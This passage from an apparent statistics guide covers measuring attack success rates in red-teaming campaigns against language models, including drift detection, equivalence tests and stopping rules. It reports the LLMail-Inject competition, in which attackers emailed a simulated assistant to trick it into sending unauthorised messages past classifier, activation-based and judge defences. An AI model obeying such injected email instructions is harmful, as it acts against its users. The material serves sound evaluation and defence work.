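Vehtari and colleagues note that one can usually prove that an MCMC simulation will reach its target distribution if it runs long enough. Nobody can prove that a hosted model or a team of human attackers will settle into a steady state, so passing a convergence diagnostic is weaker evidence of stability in an evaluation than in MCMC.

The methods also assume that correlation fades fast enough for distant trials to be nearly independent. This assumption fails when trials share a template or when an attacker remembers a successful trick indefinitely.

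Parallel series are supposed to start from different places and run independently. Four campaigns run on the same afternoon with the same account and attack generator may agree because they share those conditions. It is better to start them on different days and with different attackers. Splitting each campaign in half helps detect a change that affects all of them at once.

Methods also exist for intervals that stay valid when the success probability depends on earlier trials, which belong with stopping rules.

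### Attackers who learn

Human attackers use the results of one attempt to design the next. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition, teams emailed a simulated AI assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised message. To succeed, an attack had to get past a defence and trigger the assistant's email tool with the right details. Fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase succeeded (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025).

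For teams that eventually beat a defence, the organisers counted the submissions before the first success:

| Defence | Average submissions before first success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 88.9 | 426.2 |
| TaskTracker, which reads a model's internal activity | 159.3 | 518.5 |
| Language-model judge | 506.2 | 948.5 |

If every submission had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. Here it is 1.9 to 4.8 times as large, so the chance of success must have varied between teams, difficulty levels or over time. The figures alone don't separate learning from differences in skill. They also leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort a typical team would need.

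Learning makes the pooled rate hard to interpret. Suppose a team fails 500 times, finds an email that always works and sends it 100 times. Its pooled rate is 17% and will keep rising as long as it resends the email. That rate depends on when the team found the email and how often it chose to use it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues avoid the pooled rate for this reason. For each defence, they report the share of teams that eventually beat it, out of those that tried. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, at the level where the attack also had to steal a figure from another email, the share was 60% for the text classifier, 44% for TaskTracker, 32% for the judge and 17% for all the defences together. This is a kind of any-of-k rate where each team chose its own k, so it still depends on how long teams persisted. The organisers found a similar ranking of the defences when they included only teams that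 had solved several levels.

Before the second phase, they updated several defences at once and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Both sides had therefore changed, and the live results couldn't show how much each change contributed. But the organisers had saved the attacks and could replay them. They tested two versions of the text classifier on emails from each phase that had triggered the tool:

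| Share of attacks detected | First-phase attacks | Second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Updated classifier | 67.8% | 48.7% |

The updated classifier did better than the original on both sets of attacks, but the second-phase attacks were harder for both versions. Someone who compared the original in the first phase with the updated version in the second would see detection fall from 60.4% to 48.7% and wrongly conclude that the update had made the classifier worse. The second-phase attacks were not harder for every defence, since the TaskTracker detector built on the model Phi-3 caught 76.1% of the first-phase attacks and 89.6% of the second-phase ones.

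### Automated attackers, judges and hosted models

An automated attacker's behaviour can change during a long conversation even if its developers don't change the model. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write attacks. By rounds 20 to 30 of preliminary runs, it had abandoned its objective and was thanking the target for its insights. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contained only single-turn attacks. They lowered the limit to ten rounds and told the attacker to stay on task, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

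An evaluator who looked only at the falling success rate might credit the target's safeguards. In the main experiment, responses in the unsuccessful conversations settled into refusals by rounds six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues suggest that the targets had recognised the persistent attack, but a weakening attacker could produce a similar pattern. The pilot can't separate the two explanations because it had only one conversation for each combination of target and objective. Evaluators should therefore check samples of the attacks as well as the responses.

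A change of judge can also look like a change in the target. In the same pilot, pairs of the three judges gave identical scores on a five-point scale only 41% to 60% of the time. This doesn't show that any judge changed over time, but replacing one judge with another partway through could shift the scores. The effect on the count of successful attacks might be smaller, since all three judges agreed on the four successes and disagreed mainly about how firm a refusal was.

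In the invented campaign, a judge that became less strict could account for the whole late jump. The judge in the earlier example recognises 90% of real successes and counts 5% of failures as successes. If its false positive rate rose to about 17% for the last 100 trials, the reported rate would go from 10.9% to 22% with no change in the model.

Providers can revise a hosted judge model without notice, just as they can revise a hosted target. Sarkar selected his models by name and couldn't verify which weights produced the responses. He notes that he couldn't have told a silent revision from ordinary randomness. His software also recorded any response that took longer than 60 seconds as a connection failure. With this limit, a busier server can change the measured rate even if the model's answers stay the same.

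### Designing the run so that drift shows

The easiest defence is to interleave the trials at random, as in the invented campaign, which spreads any change over all the templates. A team comparing two systems should interleave their trials as well. This makes the comparison fair and lets the team compare blocks of time, but it does not stop the rate from drifting. Interleaving is also impossible with human attackers who learn, so the team should record each attacker's attempt number and the time.

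A fixed set of reference prompts, repeated throughout the run, helps to find the cause. The prompts must not change in response to the results. The team should also save some early responses and have the judge grade them again later. The combination distinguishes the main suspects:

| What changed | New responses to reference prompts | Grades of saved responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model or service | Success rate can change | No systematic change |
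| Judge | Success rate can change | Can change |
| Attackers | No systematic change | No systematic change |

A small reference set detects only large changes. Suppose 20 of every 100 trials use reference prompts with a success rate near 50%. The difference in success rate between the last 20 reference trials and the previous 180 then has a standard error of about 12 points. Results vary less on prompts that almost always succeed or almost always fail, so a few unexpected results are more informative. If a prompt has failed 180 times, five successes in the next 20 trials are strong evidence of a change. But a prompt that almost always fails can reveal only improvement, so the set should also include prompts that almost always succeed.

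Unlike a block comparison, a cumulative-sum chart needs no blocks chosen in advance, and it doesn't flatten like the running average. Choose a reference rate, add up the differences between each outcome and that rate, and plot the total. The slope shows how far the current rate is from the reference, and a change in the rate appears as a bend. For the invented campaign, with 12% as the reference, the values are:

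| Trials so far | Successes in the latest 100 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | −3 |
| 200 | 12 | −3 |
| 300 | 10 | −5 |
| 400 | 13 | −4 |
| 500 | 8 | −8 |
| 600 | 11 | −9 |
| 700 | 14 | −7 |
| 800 | 9 | −10 |
| 900 | 12 | −10 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 0 |

The line drifts down for 900 trials and then climbs back to zero in the last 100. It has to end at zero because the reference is the campaign's own average.

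A standard test divides the cumulative sum's largest distance from zero by √(n × variance of one outcome). With the variance within templates, this gives 10/8.6, or about 1.16, which is below the 5% critical value of 1.36, so the test misses the jump. The jump comes so near the end that too few trials follow it for the sum to grow large. The block comparison is more sensitive in this case, but the cumulative sum is better at detecting a change near the middle of a run.

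To watch for an increase while the campaign is running, the team can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that resets to zero whenever it would become negative and raises an alarm when it reaches a fixed threshold. A chart designed to detect a rise in the rate from 11% to 22%, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm in 1,000 trials, would take somewhat more than 100 trials on average to detect it. The campaign might therefore have ended before the chart raised an alarm.

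Slow drift is harder to find than a jump. If the rate climbed steadily from 10% to 14% over the 1,000 trials, a test for a straight-line trend would miss it about three times in four.

### Testing the last 100 trials

The earlier comparison of the last 100 trials (22.0%) with the first 900 (10.9%) put the difference of 11.1 points at 3.2 standard errors, but it treated differences between templates as noise. If both stretches contain nearly the same mix of templates, a strong template raises both rates equally and cancels out of the difference. Only the variance within templates remains, which is (1 − 0.3) × 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.074. The standard error of the difference is then

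√(0.074 × (1/900 + 1/100)) = 2.9 percentage points

and the difference is about 3.9 standard errors.

This calculation depends on how many of the last 100 attempts used each template. A completely random order could include five attempts with one template and none with another. The team should therefore multiply each template's overall success rate by the number of times it was used in the last 100 attempts, then add the results to get the expected number of successes. With an even mix, the expected number is 12, and the team observed 22.

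The team also has to allow for having looked at ten blocks, because an unusual result in any of them would have drawn its attention. If the rate were constant, a difference of at least 3.9 standard errors in either direction would have a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by ten (the Bonferroni correction) raises this to about 1 in 1,000. The normal approximation is rough this far from the average, but a probability this small leaves a lot of room for error. Even the less sensitive figure of 3.2 standard errors gives a corrected probability of about 1%.

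Autocorrelation is a more serious objection. If neighbouring trials had a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for templates, the standard error would be √3 times as large and the difference would be only 2.2 standard errors. That would no longer be unusual after the correction for ten blocks. The late jump could then be a chance cluster of results in a process with a constant rate.

The earlier blocks are evidence against this explanation. With that much autocorrelation, the rates of blocks of 100 trials should have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The rates of the first nine blocks had a standard deviation of only 2.0 points, slightly less than independent trials would typically produce. Bursts may have begun near the end, but then the process was not stationary either.

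### What the team may report

The team should not report that the attack success rate stabilised at 12%. It can report 12% as the average over the 1,000 trials if it also gives the two rates and says that the difference is too large to be explained by chance. The estimated increase is 11 points, plus or minus about 7. This margin is wider than the test's standard error would suggest, because outcomes vary more at a rate of 22% than at 12%.

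For the wider population of templates, the intervals are about plus or minus 6 points for the first 900 trials and plus or minus 10 for the last 100. The intervals overlap, but this doesn't contradict the test, because both include uncertainty about which templates the team chose. That uncertainty largely cancels when comparing stretches that use the same templates.

The results alone don't identify the cause. Before publishing, the team should regrade saved responses from both stretches with one judge, check its logs for timeouts and version changes, and repeat any reference prompts. It should then run another 100 trials with an even mix of the same templates. If the rate has risen to 22%, the rate in the new block should differ from the rate in the first 900 trials by about four standard errors. This time the team will have chosen the block in advance.

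If the rate in the new block is also near 22%, then about 22% is the best estimate for the current set-up, and the first 900 trials come from an earlier state. If the rate is back near 11%, the change was temporary, but the team should still report it, because an attacker could have used the system during those 100 trials.

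## Setting an equivalence margin and testing against it

The last 100 trials of the invented campaign differed clearly from the earlier ones, but a comparison of its two halves is less decisive. The first half had a rate of 10.4% and the second 13.6%, an increase of 3.2 percentage points. Because the templates were interleaved, their lasting differences largely cancel, and the standard error of the difference is

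√(0.7 × 0.12 × 0.88 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 1.72 points

The 95% interval for the increase therefore runs from about −0.2 to 6.6 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and many evaluators would report that the rate was stable. But the interval also includes an increase of 6 points, more than half the early rate.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

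A significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A test with low statistical power will rarely detect a difference, even when one exists. The AI Security Institute's results of 3 completions in 10 attempts and 6 in 10 do not differ significantly, but the 90% interval for the change runs from roughly −5 to 65 percentage points.

Correlated trials weaken the test in the same way. Suppose each half of the campaign had used its own 20 templates, with 25 attempts each. The design effect of 8.2 would then apply to both halves, and the standard error of the difference would be 5.9 percentage points. A rise in the success rate from 10.4% to 21% would not be statistically significant.

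The mistake is common in other fields. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined a popular attempt to fix the problem. Drug companies had to show that a new formulation delivered as much of a drug to the bloodstream as an existing one. They tested for a difference, and if they found none, they checked that the study would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. (This chance is the test's power.)

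Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that this rule can fail a study because it is more precise. In his example, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable. A study that observes a difference of 10 units passes if its standard error is 6 but fails if its standard error is 2, because the smaller error makes the difference statistically significant. The rule can also be too lenient. With moderately large studies, it could accept products at the edge of the acceptable range almost 10% of the time, and this rate approaches 20% as studies grow.

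If 5 points were the largest acceptable change, the invented campaign would pass under this rule, because the halves don't differ significantly and the test had an 83% chance of detecting a 5-point change. Yet the data are compatible with a change of more than 5 points. If the team had run ten times as many trials and found the same two rates, the campaign would have failed, even though the estimate would have been precise enough to rule out a 5-point change.

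### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. It assumes that the rates differ by at least the equivalence margin, and the evaluator has to show that they don't. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Schuirmann recommended. With D for the late rate minus the early rate and m for the margin, it works as follows:

1. Fix m before looking at the results.
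2. Compute D and its standard error, allowing for clusters and for correlation in time.
3. Test whether the rate has fallen by m or more. Reject this if (D + m)/SE is above 1.645.
4. Test whether the rate has risen by m or more. Reject this if (m − D)/SE is above 1.645.
5. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject.

The value 1.645 gives each test a 5% error rate. Running two tests requires no correction, because both have to succeed and the true difference can't be at both edges of the margin at once. The chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is highest, at 5%, when the true difference is exactly m.

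Both tests reject when D − 1.645 × SE is above −m and D + 1.645 × SE is below m. These two values are the ends of the 90% interval for the difference, so the evaluator can claim equivalence if the whole interval lies between −m and m. The error rate is still 5% here, even though the interval is 90% rather than the usual 95%.

For the campaign's halves and a 5-point margin, the first ratio is 8.2/1.72, or 4.8, which easily rules out a fall of 5 points or more. The second is 1.8/1.72, or 1.05, which is too small to rule out a rise of 5 points or more. The 90% interval leads to the same conclusion because it runs from 0.4 to 6.0 points, past the upper limit of 5.

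A significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes, as Lakens points out. The table shows each of them for a 5-point margin:

| Increase and trials per half | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points, 500 trials | −2.4 to 4.4 | −1.8 to 3.8 | No | Yes |
| 6.0 points, 500 trials | 2.6 to 9.4 | 3.2 to 8.8 | Yes | No |
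| 3.2 points, 5,000 trials | 2.1 to 4.3 | 2.3 to 4.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.2 points, 500 trials (the campaign) | −0.2 to 6.6 | 0.4 to 6.0 | No | No |

The campaign's result is undetermined. The 90% interval excludes zero, but the ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to the 95% interval, which includes zero. The team can report neither a change between the halves nor stability to within 5 points.

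The third row is possible because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. For example, in *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, 12 models performed equivalently in the two languages within a margin of 10 points. For four of them, a paired test on a subset of the tasks also found a significant difference, of at most 4.8 points.

Undetermined results are common where researchers have looked for them. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared language models with compressed versions, which store their numbers less precisely so that they are cheaper to run. Singh used published results for individual test questions to make 1,707 comparisons of accuracy with a 2-point margin. The result was neither equivalence nor a significant difference in 69% of the 1,398 comparisons of older models and 78% of the 309 comparisons of newer ones.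 The newer compression methods changed the models' answers less, but most of the evaluations were still too small to show that the change in accuracy was under 2 points.

### Getting the standard error right

Underestimating the standard error makes equivalence too easy to claim. In the version of the campaign with different templates in each half, the 90% interval for the difference would be about −6.5 to 12.9 points. No observed difference could then have shown equivalence at 5 points, because even a difference of zero would have an interval of plus or minus 9.7. Schuirmann's procedure cannot show equivalence when the standard error exceeds the margin divided by the critical value. An evaluator who treated the trials as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.1 points, which is small enough for the test to show equivalence if the observed difference were close to zero.

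With real results, the team can compute the late rate minus the early rate for each of the 40 templates. D is the average of these differences, and the standard error of D is their standard deviation divided by √40. If each template has about the same number of attempts in both halves, this should give nearly the same 1.72 points. Unlike the simple formula, it also allows for some templates becoming more effective while others become less so. The critical value becomes 1.685, from the t distribution with 39 degrees of freedom.

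Published equivalence tests don't always account for dependence between items. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tests whether five models scored the same at temperature 0 as at their default temperatures, with a margin of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. Its pooled translation analysis treats all items as independent, even though the same English sentences recur across six languages. The paper calls the resulting standard errors a simplification. If changing the temperature affects a sentence similarly in several languages, the confidence intervals are too narrow.

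Having very few independent units is also a problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) bases one equivalence claim on the averages of three runs in each condition. With three pairs, the critical value is 2.92 and the spread between pairs gives only a rough estimate of the standard error.

### How many trials an equivalence test needs

Lakens gives a formula for planning the number of observations in each group, on the assumption that the true difference is zero. In terms of success rates, it is

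n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × v / m²

where v is the variance of one outcome. The value 1.645 again sets the 5% error rate, and 1.282 gives 80% power. The second value is larger than the 0.842 used to plan ordinary tests because an equivalence test can fail on either side, so the 20% chance of failure is split into 10% for each.

With the campaign's within-template variance of 0.074 and a 5-point margin, the test requires about 507 trials per half. The campaign had 500, which gave it a 79% chance of showing equivalence if the rate was constant. If each half had used different templates, the team would have needed about 5,900 trials per half, from nearly 240 templates.

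The requirement grows with the inverse square of the margin. It also grows if the true difference isn't zero, because what then counts is the distance between the true difference and the edge of the margin. For interleaved templates, the approximate number of trials per half for 80% power is:

| Margin | No true difference | True difference of 1 point | True difference of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
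| 5 points | 507 | 600 | 1,020 |
| 3 points | 1,410 | 2,290 | 9,140 |
| 2 points | 3,170 | 9,140 | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because the true difference equals the margin, so the test will pass only about 5% of the time, however large the sample. A team that expects a small drift should plan for more trials than the first column suggests.

Singh's table of required sample sizes for popular benchmarks uses 0.842 where it should use 1.282. If the true difference is zero, those sizes give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%, so they should be about 39% larger. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, testing a typical compressed model with a 2-point margin would require about 3,000 questions instead of 2,164.

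Singh pairs the two models' answers by question, so the variance depends only on how often one model is right where the other is wrong. According to the table, treating the answers as independent would raise the requirement by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark.

### Choosing the margin from the decision

The margin is a judgment about which changes matter, so you can't set it with statistics alone. Schuirmann left it to experts in medicine and pharmacology, "not [...] the statistician". For an attack success rate, the people who will act on the result should choose the margin, and they can do so in several ways.

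A release threshold can determine the margin. Suppose a company will release the system only if the success rate across the population of templates is below 20%. Excluding the late jump, the upper end of the campaign's interval for that rate was about 18%. A rise of more than 2 points could take it over the limit, so the margin should be no more than 2 points. If the limit were 30%, the margin could be as large as 12 points.

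A team can also set the margin from the gap between models. If it wants to say that this model is safer than a rival with a rate of 18%, the gap is 6 points. If both rates drifted 3 points towards each other, the gap would close, so each model needs a margin below 3 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses similar reasoning to test whether eight top-scoring models were equivalent to each other. It set the margin at 5 points because the gap between those models and the next group was 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

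**The margin can be based on the harm of a missed change.** Suppose attackers make 200,000 attempts a month against the deployed system. Each percentage-point rise in the attack success rate means 2,000 more successful attacks a month. If the company's staff could handle only 1,000 more, the margin should be half a point. An interleaved campaign would need about 50,600 trials per half to test that margin, so the company would probably do better to monitor the deployed system.

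If only an increase would do harm, the team can leave out the test for a fall. This reduces the requirement at a 5-point margin from 507 to 366 trials per half. The campaign would still fail, because it didn't pass the upper test. The team has to make this choice in advance too, and a fall may matter for other reasons, such as when a broken attack tool causes it.

Some studies base the margin on the noise in the measurements. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. This approach is reasonable if people reading the scores could not notice a smaller difference. It is less suitable for attacks, where a small increase in the success rate can do real damage even if a short evaluation campaign can't detect it.

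Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to test. For 500 interleaved trials per half, that is 5.0 points. The margin in this example is therefore about the smallest the campaign could support, which is not evidence that a 5-point change is harmless. A safety team that sets its margin this way should say so, because readers will otherwise assume that somebody judged the margin acceptable.

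### Absolute and relative margins

An absolute margin is a fixed number of percentage points, while a relative margin is a share of the rate. The two can differ greatly when rates are low. A 5-point margin around 12% allows anything from 7% to 17%. Around 1%, the same margin allows a rise to almost 6%, which is almost six times as many successful attacks. It places no limit on a fall, since the rate can drop by only one point.

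Such a test is also far too easy to pass. For independent trials with a success rate of 1%, the planning formula gives only 68 trials per half, and the team would expect less than one success in each half. It would typically be basing its claim of stability on at most one success across both halves.

A relative margin of 25% would allow changes of 3 percentage points at a rate of 12%, and of 0.25 percentage points at 1%. Drug regulators have long used relative margins, often treating differences of up to 20% as clinically unimportant. The drawback is that rarer events need more trials. If trials are independent, a 25% margin needs about 2,000 trials per half at a rate of 12% and about 27,000 at 1%. An evaluator who can't run that many might choose a wider relative margin, such as one that allows the rate to double, if the decision allows it.

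The early rate is an estimate, so a relative margin based on it is uncertain too. The evaluator should build the interval for the ratio of the two rates instead of treating 25% of the observed early rate as a known number.

Margins in standard deviations are a third option, common in psychology, but they are hard to interpret for success rates. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations of a single outcome is 10 percentage points at a success rate of 50%, 6.5 points at 12% and 2 points at 1%, where it would allow the rate to triple. Lakens advises using raw units if researchers don't want the margin to change with the spread of the data.

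### Why the margin has to come first

If the team sets the margin after seeing that the campaign's 90% interval ends at 6.0 points, it could choose 6.1 and claim equivalence. The 5% error rate would then no longer hold, because the team could always choose a margin wide enough for the test to pass.

Small changes in the margin can reverse a conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Publishing results for several margins, as this paper does, is useful, but readers need to know which one the researchers had chosen for the main claim.

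Singh's own audit shows how easily a margin can be set after the results are known. It covered 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, none of which stated a margin in advance. The plan was to test each claim against a margin of 2 points, and also against the claim's own margin if it had one. Singh at first used the largest difference each source reported as its margin, which raised the number of claims with too few test questions from one to five. Singh later withdrew this reading because nobody had set those differences as limits, and the final count was one of the 11 claims that could be assessed.

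A margin fixed in advance can still be too wide for the claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of 5 points, the same size as the effect the comparison was supposed to exclude. A true effect of 4.9 points would therefore count as equivalence, though it is practically the same as an effect that would count as a finding.

Before the run, the team should write down the target rate, the margin and the reason for choosing it, which trials it will compare, and how it will calculate the standard error. The published claim should include the margin, as in "the early and late rates were equivalent to within 5 points". The team also has to decide when to test. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) includes an equivalence margin among its rules for ending an evaluation early, but repeated testing requires wider intervals than a single test at the end.

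### The Bayesian region of practical equivalence

Bayesian statisticians use a similar method. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference is before the trials, and update it with the results to get a posterior distribution. The highest density interval (HDI) contains the most plausible 95% of the posterior distribution. The region of practical equivalence (ROPE) is the range of differences that the evaluator regards as negligible, like the equivalence margin.

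*Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* explains the decision rule. If the whole HDI lies inside the ROPE, the evaluator accepts that there is no practical difference. If the whole HDI lies outside the ROPE, the evaluator rejects that claim. If the two partly overlap, the evaluator withholds judgment. The UK AI Security Institute used the rule to check the software in *Knowing When to Stop*.

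In a blog post, Lakens (2017) quotes the psychologists Kruschke and Liddell, who call the procedure "somewhat analogous" to equivalence testing. With plenty of data and a prior that favours no particular value, the HDI is almost the same as a confidence interval, and the two methods usually agree. They can still disagree for several reasons:

- The ROPE rule normally uses a 95% interval, while TOST uses a 90% one. With a margin of 6.5 points, the campaign's halves would pass TOST, because the 90% interval ends at 6.0. Under the ROPE rule they would be undecided, because the 95% interval ends at 6.6.
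- The ROPE rule demands more before it recognises a difference. The late jump of 11 points had a 95% interval of about 4 to 18. This excludes zero, so the change is significant, but the interval overlaps a region of plus or minus 5 points.
- The prior can affect the verdict. A strong prior belief that the system hasn't changed will pull the estimate towards zero and narrow the interval, which makes it easier to accept equivalence.
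- The verdict can depend on the scale of measurement.

*The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it* (Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the last point with an invented hamster that identifies safe cheese correctly 32 times out of 47. Its owners regard any success rate from 47% to 53% as guessing. On the probability scale, the HDI runs from 54.2% to 80.0%, entirely outside the ROPE, so they conclude that the hamster isn't guessing. One of them prefers odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale, the ROPE is 0.89 to 1.13 and the HDI is 1.02 to 3.61. The intervals now overlap, so the same data and prior lead to no decision.

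This happens because changing the scale stretches some parts of the distribution more than others, which changes which values have the highest density. Etz and colleagues recommend an interval that leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side. Converting the ends of this interval to another scale gives the ends of the corresponding interval on that scale, so the verdict stays the same. This can matter for attack success rates, because many Bayesian programs work with log odds and convert the results to percentages only at the end.

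Like the standard error in TOST, the Bayesian model has to allow for shared templates.

### What equal halves can hide

Even a well-designed test comparing the two halves can miss a late change, because the last 100 trials make up only a fifth of the second half. A 25-point jump confined to those trials would shift that half's rate by 5 points.

Suppose the first half of the campaign had also produced 68 successes. Both halves would have had a success rate of 13.6%, and the 90% interval for the difference would have been about plus or minus 3 points. The team could have claimed equivalence within a 5-point margin, even though 22% of the last 100 trials succeeded.

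Comparing only the last 100 trials with the first 900 would make the test more sensitive to such a jump, but even if the rate were constant, the comparison would show equivalence at a 5-point margin only about 8% of the time. For 80% power, the final block would need at least 254 trials, however many came before it. A team that wants to claim stability up to the end of the run should therefore plan a final block of at least that size, and use a block comparison or a cumulative-sum chart to look for shorter changes.

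Equal averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. An update to a safeguard could also block some attack templates and let others through, leaving the overall rate at 12%. Someone who only needs the average might accept this, but an attacker would switch to the templates that now work. The team should list the early and late results for each template alongside the equivalence test.

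## Stopping rules for evaluators who look at results as they arrive

Ordinary intervals and tests assume that evaluators fix the number of trials in advance and compute the result once. Many evaluators instead watch the rate as trials come in, and stop when the interval looks narrow enough or a difference becomes significant. A 95% interval computed this way can miss the true rate far more than 5% of the time.

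### What repeated looks do to the error rate

Each look at the results is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate, and an evaluator who stops at the first striking interval will often stop at one of the misses. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969, as Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, note. For independent trials and equally spaced looks, the classical figures are:

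| Number of looks | Chance that at least one 95% interval excludes the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 42% |

With unlimited looks, the chance rises to 100%.

Suppose a company will release a system only if its attack success rate is below 20%, and the true rate is exactly 20%. If a team computes one interval, there is a 2.5% chance that it will lie wholly below the limit, but a team that checks 20 times and stops at the first such interval has about a 12% chance of finding one.

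Khosravi and Huo measured the same effect on simulated leaderboards. They gave six equally accurate models 2,000 test items and checked the ranking 200 times. Two standard tests with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked one model above another at some point in 30% and 51% of runs. The repeated checks caused the excess errors, since the rates were only 3.3% and 3.6% with a single check at a planned time.

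A team can safely look at results as they arrive, for example to catch an expired login or a crashed server, as long as it does not end or extend the run because of the success rate.

### Four rules and their costs

The table compares four stopping rules for estimating a population rate of about 12% to within 3 points. The team makes five attempts with each new template, and the intraclass correlation is 0.3, as in the invented campaign. The variance of a single template's success rate is therefore 0.3 × 0.1056 + 0.7 × 0.1056/5, or about 0.046.

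| Rule | When the team may look | Guarantee | Templates | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed run length | Once, at the end | About 95% at that look | 199 | 995 |
| Five planned looks | After every 60 templates | About 95% for all five looks together | 300 | 1,500 |
| Fixed-width stopping | At any time, but it may act only on the width | Close to 95% if the target width is small | About 199 | About 995 |
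| Confidence sequence | After every template | 95% for all looks together | About 476 | About 2,380 |

With a **fixed run length**, the team estimates the variance from a pilot, calculates the number of templates, runs them all and computes one confidence interval. This rule needs the fewest trials if the pilot is right. If the team had assumed an intraclass correlation of 0.1, it would have planned only 127 templates and ended with an interval of plus or minus 3.7 points. It could not then add templates until the result looked better without losing the interval's coverage guarantee.

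In **group sequential testing**, which clinical trials often use, the team fixes the number of interim looks in advance and widens every interval to account for them. With five looks, Pocock's version multiplies the standard error by 2.41 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance that at least one of the five intervals misses the true rate at about 5%, but the team needs about 50% more templates to make the final interval as narrow as it would be with a single look.

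The added burden is worthwhile if an early result could settle a decision. With a release limit of 20% and an observed rate of 12%, the interval after the first 60 templates would run from 5.3% to 18.7%. The team could stop there, after 300 trials. If the true rate is 12%, the first look will settle the question about two times in three.

The O'Brien–Fleming version saves most of the error allowance for the end. Its multiplier falls from 4.56 at the first of five looks to 2.04 at the last, so the full run needs only 215 templates. But the interval at the first look would be plus or minus 15 points, too wide to settle anything but an extreme result.

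### Fixed-width stopping and the clustering trap

Under a fixed-width rule, the team keeps adding trials until the interval is narrow enough. This does less damage than waiting for a significant result, because the width depends on the variance rather than on which side of a limit the estimate falls. The team also doesn't need to know the variance in advance.

The rule still has a small bias. The variance is lower at a success rate of 10% than at 14%, so a run with unusually few successes stops sooner. For independent trials with a true rate of 12% and a target of plus or minus 3 points, the final estimate would be about 0.2 points too low on average. A larger error can occur at the start. At this rate, the first ten trials all fail 28% of the time. The standard error is then zero and the run stops immediately, so the team should set a minimum number of trials.

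The coverage approaches 95% as the target width shrinks, provided the standard error is right. Suppose the team had stopped the invented campaign as soon as the naive interval reached plus or minus 3 points. At a rate of 12%, this takes

0.1056 × (1.96/0.03)² = about 451 trials

By then, the team would have made about 11.3 attempts with each of its 40 templates. The design effect would be 1 + 10.3 × 0.3, or about 4.1, so the 451 trials would give about as much information as 110 independent ones. The true half-width would be about 6.1 points, twice the reported figure. An interval of plus or minus 3 points would contain the population rate only about two thirds of the time. The team would also have stopped long before the last 100 trials, when the success rate doubled.

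With the correct standard error, the rule would never stop, because 5.5 points is the narrowest half-width that 40 templates can give.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the target rate, however often one looks. Howard and colleagues set out much of the modern theory in 2021. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build their sequences from imaginary bets, which show why the guarantee holds under repeated looks.

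To test a candidate rate m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the true rate is different. Before each trial, the gambler chooses a stake λ. After an outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(y − m)

If m is the true rate, this factor averages 1, so the gambler cannot make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If it reaches 20, the evaluator rejects m. The remaining rates form the 95% confidence sequence.

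For example, with a candidate rate of 30% and a stake of −1, each failure multiplies the capital by 1.3 and each success multiplies it by 0.3. If the true rate is 30%, the average factor is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1. If the true rate is 12%, the capital tends to grow, and would reach 20 after about 35 independent trials.

The gambler's capital is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis.

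Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so many methods average over a range of stakes. With one such average, the half-width of a 95% confidence sequence after n scores between 0 and 1 is

half-width = √( w(n + h) × ln(400(n + h)/h) ) / n

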